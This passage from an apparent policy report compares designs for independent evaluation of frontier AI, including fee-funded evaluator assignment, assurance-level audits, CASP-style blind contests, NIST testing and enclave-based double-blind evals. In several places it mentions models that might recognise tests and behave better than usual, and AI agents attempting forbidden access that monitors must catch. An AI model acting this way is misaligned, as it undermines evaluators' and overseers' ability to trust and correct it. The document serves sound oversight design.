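In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that developers all pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. The nonprofit would replace a company's evaluator after a set period.

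Koivula and Tlaie hoped the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would start the fund. But a company that pays voluntarily can stop paying when it dislikes the results. Kalkar and colleagues see this weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

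Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require companies by law to pay. In their design, published in November 2026, a licensing body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work, and later reviews the quality of that work. A separately governed fund administrator within the licensing body collects the fees, assigns the IVOs and pays them. Neither the companies nor the IVOs have any part in governing the administrator.

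An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The company pays a fee in advance, based on the likely amount of work.
2. IVOs bid for the job by submitting plans that set out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. An allocation committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the costs of the others. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
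4. The company may object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not pick a replacement.
5. The IVO does the evaluation and gets paid as it completes each stage, whatever it finds.
6. The company and the licensing body get the full report. Regulators and courts can get it if the company has to correct something. The public gets a short statement of what the IVO evaluated, the overall result and its limits.

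If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the IVO still lacked what it needed, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company could not pass by withholding documents.

Kalkar and colleagues would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which would address the worry about consulting firms like Accenture. An evaluator who owned shares in the company, or whose immediate family did, would have to step aside.

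Paying evaluators the same fee whatever they find removes one incentive to please the company, but does not reward accuracy. In Gujarat, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of a second team. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose that the licensing body review some evaluations, chosen partly at random, and that the administrator consider the results when assigning later work. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

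The precedents support parts of this design better than the whole. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises US auditors and gets its money from compulsory fees on companies, and the fees that drug companies pay for government review of their products. Both show that a law can make an industry pay for its own oversight. But US public companies still choose their own auditors, and the government reviews drugs itself. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer because it can order a review of a financial firm, choose the reviewer and make the firm pay.

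Kalkar and colleagues would also have IVOs evaluate much more than frontier models. A school's AI tutor, for example, might need an evaluator who understood both AI and education. Each finding would apply only to a particular version and use of a system, so a model might need an evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. They argue that the present focus on catastrophes lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms. That is a fair point, but their proposal would multiply the work for a field already short of people, and they do not estimate the fees.

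They acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe do not exist yet. They also report that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed self-regulation under a "voluntary accord", so a compulsory fund would need support it now lacks.

### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how thorough an audit should be than on who should assign it. Under its proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's own claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practices.

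Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, to show how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more closely at risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

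Such labels would make it harder to mistake a limited test, like METR's in September, for a full review. The conclusions would also expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stopped being true, for example because the company changed the model.

Brundage and colleagues are less definite about money. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving in either direction between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. They want urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their list of next steps doesn't include a common fund or central assignment of auditors. A developer could presumably still choose among accredited auditors.

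A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would keep the auditors honest. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Both proposals come from people who have an interest in the market they want to create. The Kalkar paper's four authors are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Two of them also organize a project that supplies methods for testing AI in everyday use, the kind of evaluation the paper calls for more of. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors on the staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models. Another works at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing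 Independent Verification Framework*. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that not every author endorses every claim. People who do this work are well placed to know what it requires, but they may overestimate how much of it is needed.

### Could developers capture the new bodies?

If developers can't choose their evaluators, they will have more reason to influence whoever chooses them. Kalkar and colleagues reply that no single institution in their design both makes the rules and checks that people follow them. Companies could give technical advice on a request for bids, but could not vote on who gets the work. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that the licensing body need not belong to the government, which could protect it from political changes and public-sector pay limits.

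This should stop a company from buying a friendly evaluator, but it would do less to prevent subtler influence. A few large developers would supply much of the money and could lobby over the fees. Many of the experts running the bodies would come from the same small community as the developers' employees and might share their views on AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues admit that such ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones and ask for more research.

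California's agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things the agency does not, but consulting them will also give their employers a say in the standards used to judge those companies.

### Would small evaluators survive?

Licensing might also shut out small evaluators that cannot afford lawyers, secure offices and months of paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues would scale the requirements to an organization's size. For example, a small IVO could submit detailed procedures and declarations of conflicts of interest instead of setting up a compliance department. It could get a license for one specialty or join a group led by a larger IVO. The fund would also offer grants to newcomers. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest tiered certificates and joint teams.

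The federal bill would let an IVO subcontract to specialists, but each subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts and confidentiality for its part of the work. That is sensible for security, but it limits how much subcontracting would ease the burden on small specialists.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. One such lawsuit could bankrupt a small evaluator, so without protection only large firms might take the job. But the Act would also protect IVOs that were merely careless. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices, which seems a better compromise.

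### Immature methods and trade secrets

It may be too early to license people to use methods that nobody has shown to work. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree. They would base the first licenses on things a licensing body can already check, such as expertise and quality control, and add requirements as researchers validate the methods. IVOs would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question. Brundage and colleagues propose using the assurance levels to show the limits of each audit and funding research to make the higher levels possible.

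These replies are convincing as long as an evaluator is free to say "we don't know". The federal bill requires an IVO to judge whether safeguards are adequate, though it also lets the IVO describe what limited its assessment. A developer facing a deadline will probably prefer an IVO that gives a clear yes. Illinois avoids much of this problem because its evaluators mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, which is easier to determine but less informative.

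Developers also worry that public reports will reveal their secrets. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators, confidentiality agreements, and controlled rooms or computer systems that limit copying. An IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its license. They concede that nobody has established how much protection is enough.

Their solution could leave the public with less detail than METR publishes now, which could make it harder for outside researchers to check the reasoning. The public would get only a short statement on each evaluation and anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The licensing body would see the full report, and so would a regulator if the company had to correct something.

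## Which of CASP's separations could be used for frontier AI

CASP has inspired several proposals for testing AI. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which is about AI systems that predict the results of experiments, credits CASP and two other blind challenges with establishing that the answer must stay hidden until scoring. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) recommends similar challenges for programs that simulate atoms, alongside benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). It argues that challenges reward groups for solving a real problem, while fixed benchmarks reward them for tuning their programs to the test. It also warns that challenges are hard to organize and expensive, especially when they need new experiments.

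*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes many of CASP's rules without mentioning CASP. In its proposed contest for large language models, organizers would keep the questions sealed, developers would commit to one version of a model before seeing them, and everything would become public afterward. The paper cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new grade-school math problems to resemble a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 13 percent lower on the new problems than on the public ones. Cruz and Aji have not yet tried out their contest.

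These proposals concern what AI systems can do. Governments and the public also want to know whether a developer's safety claims are true, and CASP's rules are less suited to answering that question.

| Part of CASP | Why it works there | Does frontier AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organizer | Competitors only send in answers, so organizers need little from them | Yes for models on sale, no for internal ones |
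| Outside judges | An experiment supplies the answer, and enough experts can judge it | Often for abilities, rarely for safety claims |
| Masked names | There are many entries, and most look alike | Partly for written answers, no for a review inside a company |
| Rotation | New judges can start quickly, with standard scores to help them | Yes for scientific questions, not yet for reviews inside companies |
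| No veto for competitors | Results reveal few secrets and are safe to publish | Mostly for test scores, partly for internal evidence |
| Fixed rounds | Results stay useful for about two years | Only if the rounds are much more frequent |

### Who runs the test and who judges it

CASP's organizers send out a sequence and get back a structure, so they never need a competitor's program. The organizer of an AI test could do much the same with any model on sale by paying for access like other customers. To test an unreleased model, the organizer needs the developer's permission.

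Because there are few frontier AI developers, each has more power over the organizer than a CASP laboratory does. Few readers would have noticed if one of the 110 laboratories in the 2024 round had stayed away, but if one of five AI developers refuses to take part, the evaluation loses a fifth of the field, possibly including the best model. An organizer who depends on voluntary entries therefore has a strong reason to keep every developer happy.

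Designing the test is also not enough to make an evaluator independent. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the computers, money and model access were at most partly independent.

Cruz and Aji would split the work among four groups. One would set the rules, one would select and seal the questions, one would run the models and one would write the report. People who contribute questions could not enter a model in the same round unless the organizers kept them strictly away from the sealed material. This would separate the roles more cleanly than CASP does, where an organizer works at the Prediction Center and co-writes assessments. But it would need more people, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the committees could fail.

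Outside judges are useful only if they have something to judge against. CASP's assessors compare predictions with a measured protein structure, and some questions about AI also have a clear answer. If a model is used to find a flaw in a piece of software, an expert can check whether the flaw is real. It is harder to test whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon, because nobody can let a terrorist try. No experiment can show that a model will never try to escape its developer's control, so the most evaluators can report is that they looked for such attempts and found none.

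Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent tests and see no failures. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that people use a million times a day could fail 3,000 times a day. This limit assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. If the model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual, the true rate could be higher. CASP doesn't have this problem, because protein-structure programs don't recognize a competition and change their predictions.

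### Hiding the names of five competitors

Some studies already hide the identity of AI systems from judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical experts compared pairs of answers drawn at random from four systems. The experts saw both answers in the same format and were not told which systems wrote them. The researchers gave less weight to a version of the test that showed citations, because a system's choice of sources and citation style might reveal who made it.

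With so few systems, a judge guessing at random among five developers would be right 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent among the 200 groups in CASP's 2024 round. Someone who uses these models every day would probably do much better than chance. Short answers in a fixed format would make the developer harder to identify.

AI judges bring another problem, because they might favor answers that resemble their own even without knowing who produced them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents. The AI judges saw only anonymous labels until the grading was over, but every judge belonged to the same model family as one of the products, and two judges were each the same model that a product used. The researchers used a panel of judges from different families to limit this bias. Cruz and Aji would not rely on AI judges alone.

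CASP's scoring would need to change too. With only five entries, no z-score can be higher than 2, even if one model is right every time and the other four always fail. Fixed quality classes like CAPRI's would avoid this.

### Dates and publication

Two-year-old CASP results are still somewhat useful to biologists. But AI developers replace their models within months, so a test on CASP's timetable would mostly cover models that few people still use.

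*CAMEO* describes a faster test of structure prediction, a platform that complements CASP with automated blind tests every week, using sequences that the Protein Data Bank releases shortly before the structures. Automated scoring makes weekly testing possible, but it would not suit questions that need a human judge. Cruz and Aji's sample schedule takes 13 to 18 weeks from the call for questions to the end of testing. An organizer who started each round as soon as the last one ended could run about three a year.

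Fixed dates are still worth having because they stop a developer from delaying evaluation until its model looks good. A developer could skip a round, though, so the organizer should publish the names of those that declined.

CASP can also publish almost everything after a round ends. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes Cruz and Aji's sealed exam as a temporary version of a private test, because other researchers can repeat the scoring once the data are public.

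This would be reckless if a model's answer were a working attack on widely used software. For such cases, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication, cutting the dangerous details, or coordinating the disclosure with the people affected. The organizer could still publish the score. To preserve independence, the organizer rather than the developer should decide what is too dangerous to publish.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to give developers a veto, because a test that uses only a model's answers reveals little about how the developer built it. Developers have a better case for a veto when evaluators have worked inside the company.

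### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for years without giving vendors control over the results. A vendor compiles its software into a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read, encrypts it, and sends it to NIST. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the vendor has not seen, and publishes the results under the vendor's name.

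NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries. Vendors can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only before NIST receives their software, so they cannot see their scores first. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business property, to use it only for the agreed test and not to share it without permission.

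Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, describe further safeguards:

- NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its machines as on the vendor's.
- The software may not contact any outside server. If it tries, NIST stops all the vendor's tests, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation.
- A vendor may submit only one program every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test data.

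NIST tests programs in the order they arrive, not in rounds, and updates its comparison after each one. It can reuse its photographs because they stay private, which makes it hard to tune programs to them. CASP needs new targets for each round because it publishes the answers.

Vendors still take part in NIST's face recognition tests, even though NIST publishes their results by name. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 report on nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, which NIST tested on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST has since renamed the program and split it in two, but kept the procedures for taking part. Neurotechnology, a vendor, counts 451 algorithms, one per developer, in the current results table for one of the tests. Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition* that the tests are free and stresses that they are not a certification.

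NIST is both organizer and judge, which CASP's founders wanted to avoid. This works because the scoring is almost mechanical, since two photographs either show the same person or don't. The answers still contain some mistakes. Grother notes that a database sometimes lists one person under two identities, so the software appears to make an error when it correctly matches them. Outsiders cannot rerun the test on the private photographs, so they have to trust NIST, though NIST does not sell face recognition itself.

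Frontier AI would be harder to test this way. The weights of a leading model are among a company's most valuable secrets, and running it may take a large cluster of specialized chips. Many questions about its behavior also can't be scored mechanically. NIST has tried a broader kind of AI test, but on a small scale. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications for scenarios such as planning meals and avoiding TV spoilers.

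### Keeping both the model and the questions secret

Developers may not have to hand over their models to have them evaluated. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test a Google model on questions that Google was not supposed to see.

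The process works roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud computer.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Neither can see what the other has uploaded.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. If part of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
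5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

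Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical paper is more cautious. AVERI had to accept that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was too hard to replace with open code. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An evaluator who distrusted Google would therefore still have had to rely on it for several parts of the test. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google among the early funders of the software that coordinated the test.

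Most of these weaknesses look fixable. For example, the evaluator could rent a computer from another company. Trask and colleagues say that the method requires less than 5 percent extra computing, and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. But the pilot used one chip and a small model. The largest models need many connected machines, and the team has not yet shown that the method works for them.

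An enclave also protects only against leaks. It can't tell the evaluator which questions to ask or whether the model is behaving normally.

### A capability round, step by step

CASP's rules fit best for questions that a laboratory is about to answer anyway. An organizer could use unpublished research results to test how well AI models predict the outcomes of experiments in fields such as chemistry, materials science, cell biology, genetics and neuroscience.

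1. **Collect the questions.** The organizer asks laboratories for experiments that will finish within a few months and asks them to keep the results secret until then. It should ask before the results are known where possible. Laboratories might otherwise offer mostly successes, and a model could do well by always predicting that the experiment worked.
2. **Check and seal them.** Scientists remove questions that are ambiguous or too easy to guess. The organizer then publishes a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed the questions.
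3. **Freeze the models.** Each developer names one version of one model before seeing any question.
4. **Run them.** The organizer gives every model the same time, tools and budget.
5. **Mask and judge.** The organizer puts the answers into a standard format and replaces the names with numbers. Three outside scientists in each field compare the predictions with the results and finish their ranking before they learn the names.
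6. **Publish.** On a date fixed in advance, the organizer releases every score by name, followed by the questions, answers and judges' analysis. A developer may report a scoring error but may not withdraw.

The models should have tools because, as *Science Prediction Universe* points out, a test that only requires an immediate answer measures a model's memory and reasoning but not its ability to gather new evidence.

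Such a round would probably measure something that ordinary exams miss. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) supports this with the finding stated in its title. It also suggests that AI judges could reduce the work in step 2. In that study, AI judges and ten people, most of them graduate-level researchers, screened questions by the same criteria, and the AI judges were on average stricter about removing bad ones.

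Finding enough experiments may be the hardest part. If a model gets 70 percent of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 400 questions, it is about 4.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, but leading models may still be too close to tell apart. The 2024 CASP round got its 101 targets from 56 laboratories. At that rate, 400 questions would take about 220 laboratories. One laboratory could supply several questions about the same experiment, but a single error about the experiment might lead a model to get them all wrong, so they would add less information than questions about different experiments.

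The judges would also need the power to drop a question when the experiment is found to be flawed. Cruz and Aji describe how Vendrow and colleagues corrected a popular set of math problems. Two models had made the same number of errors on the original set, but one made eight times as many as the other on the corrected set.

If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the organizer also cannot be sure that the named version produced the answers, or that it did so without hidden help. Cruz and Aji would report such results separately, as less certain than those from models the organizers run themselves, and would repeat a few questions to see if the answers change over time. An enclave would be a stronger safeguard, and it would reassure laboratories that do not want an AI company to see their unpublished ideas.

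### Reviewing a claim that a model is safe

Judges assessing a safety claim have to look inside the company, so they will know which company it is. A review could still keep several of CASP's other protections.

1. **State the claim.** "Our model is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the company's monitoring system catches at least 95 percent of its AI agents' attempts to get access they should not have. The claim should name the model and the monitoring system.
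2. **Appoint the team.** Someone other than the developer chooses it, perhaps a fund administrator like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose.
3. **Set the standard.** Before seeing the evidence, the team writes down what would make it reject the claim. This partly replaces masking, because a team that later wanted to be lenient would have to depart from its own published standard.
4. **Examine the company.** The team gets the access it needs to test the claim, and it looks at records of ordinary work as well as at tests.
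5. **Get a second opinion.** Another team examines the same claim separately.
6. **Publish.** The report says whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The developer may ask for redactions, but an outside official decides.
7. **Set an end date.** The verdict lapses when the model or the monitoring system changes substantially. A serious incident leads to a new review.

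Suppose the team stages 200 attempts to get forbidden access, and the monitoring system catches 180. That is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the team would reject the claim that the system catches 95 percent. If the system catches 196, the claim looks sound for the kinds of attempts the team thought of, though a clever agent might think of others.

The team therefore needs employee-like access, as in an embedded assessment. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists specific needs, including a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular discussions with the company's technical staff. Open Philanthropy expects access to become harder to obtain as developers tighten security, so it may be wise to settle these terms soon.

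Records of the model's ordinary work are valuable because the model may not have thought it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option. These would stop staff from preparing for the evaluators, but the model might still recognize a test.

The second team's results can help estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 10 weaknesses and the second finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the weaknesses, there are 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams found 14 different ones between them, so about 6 remain. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. CASP's two RNA teams could compare their rankings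 with measured structures. Two safety teams have no such answer to consult, but they can use their overlap to estimate roughly how much they both missed.

The biggest weakness of this design is that a developer could choose a claim it knows it can meet. A regulator or the appointing body should therefore decide which subjects the claims must cover. Charnock and colleagues suggest three as a minimum: how well the company monitors its internal agents, how well it restricts what they can do, and whether its models are aligned. Alignment is the hardest of these to turn into a precise claim, so a team may often have to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

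Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. CASP doesn't need this requirement, because a predictor who ignores an assessor's advice puts nobody in danger.

### How many teams rotation would take

If each category needs one team per round, and a team must rest after each round it judges, the number of teams needed is the number of categories multiplied by one more than the number of rest rounds. Five categories with two rounds of rest need 5 × (2 + 1) = 15 qualified teams. CASP uses fewer teams because it doesn't require rest.

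The organizers of a capability round could probably find enough judges. Fifteen teams of three would require 45 scientists, who would need to understand their own field but not how AI models work. First Proof recruited 30 mathematicians to referee just ten problems. With 80 questions per field and five models, each team would have 400 answers to grade. If two judges each spent ten minutes on every answer, each team member would work for about 44 hours.

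Frequent rounds make rotation less effective, though. Two rounds of rest last four years in CASP, but only eight months with three rounds a year. To give judges two years off, the organizer would need six rounds of rest and therefore 35 teams.

Safety reviews need far more people with much rarer skills. Reviewing six developers in three subjects takes 18 teams if each team can handle only one review at a time. If every team then had to sit out two rounds, the reviews would need 54 teams. With six people per team, the size of METR's group at Anthropic in October, that would be 324 people. So far only METR and Redwood Research have done such work with employee-like access. Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to have strong security and a record of probing AI systems for weaknesses. These requirements are sensible but would keep out many newcomers.

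Teams could instead move from one developer to the next without resting. Eighteen teams would then be enough, and no team would return to the same developer for five rounds. But each team would see the secrets of several rival developers, so developers would probably object. They would have less to fear if evaluators could not take documents away, but evaluators would still remember what they had read.

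Rotating people within a team would be more realistic for now. If two of six members left after each review, nobody would stay for more than three reviews, and four people would always know the company's systems. However, replacing individuals would not make METR less dependent on Anthropic for access as long as Anthropic decides which organization to let in.
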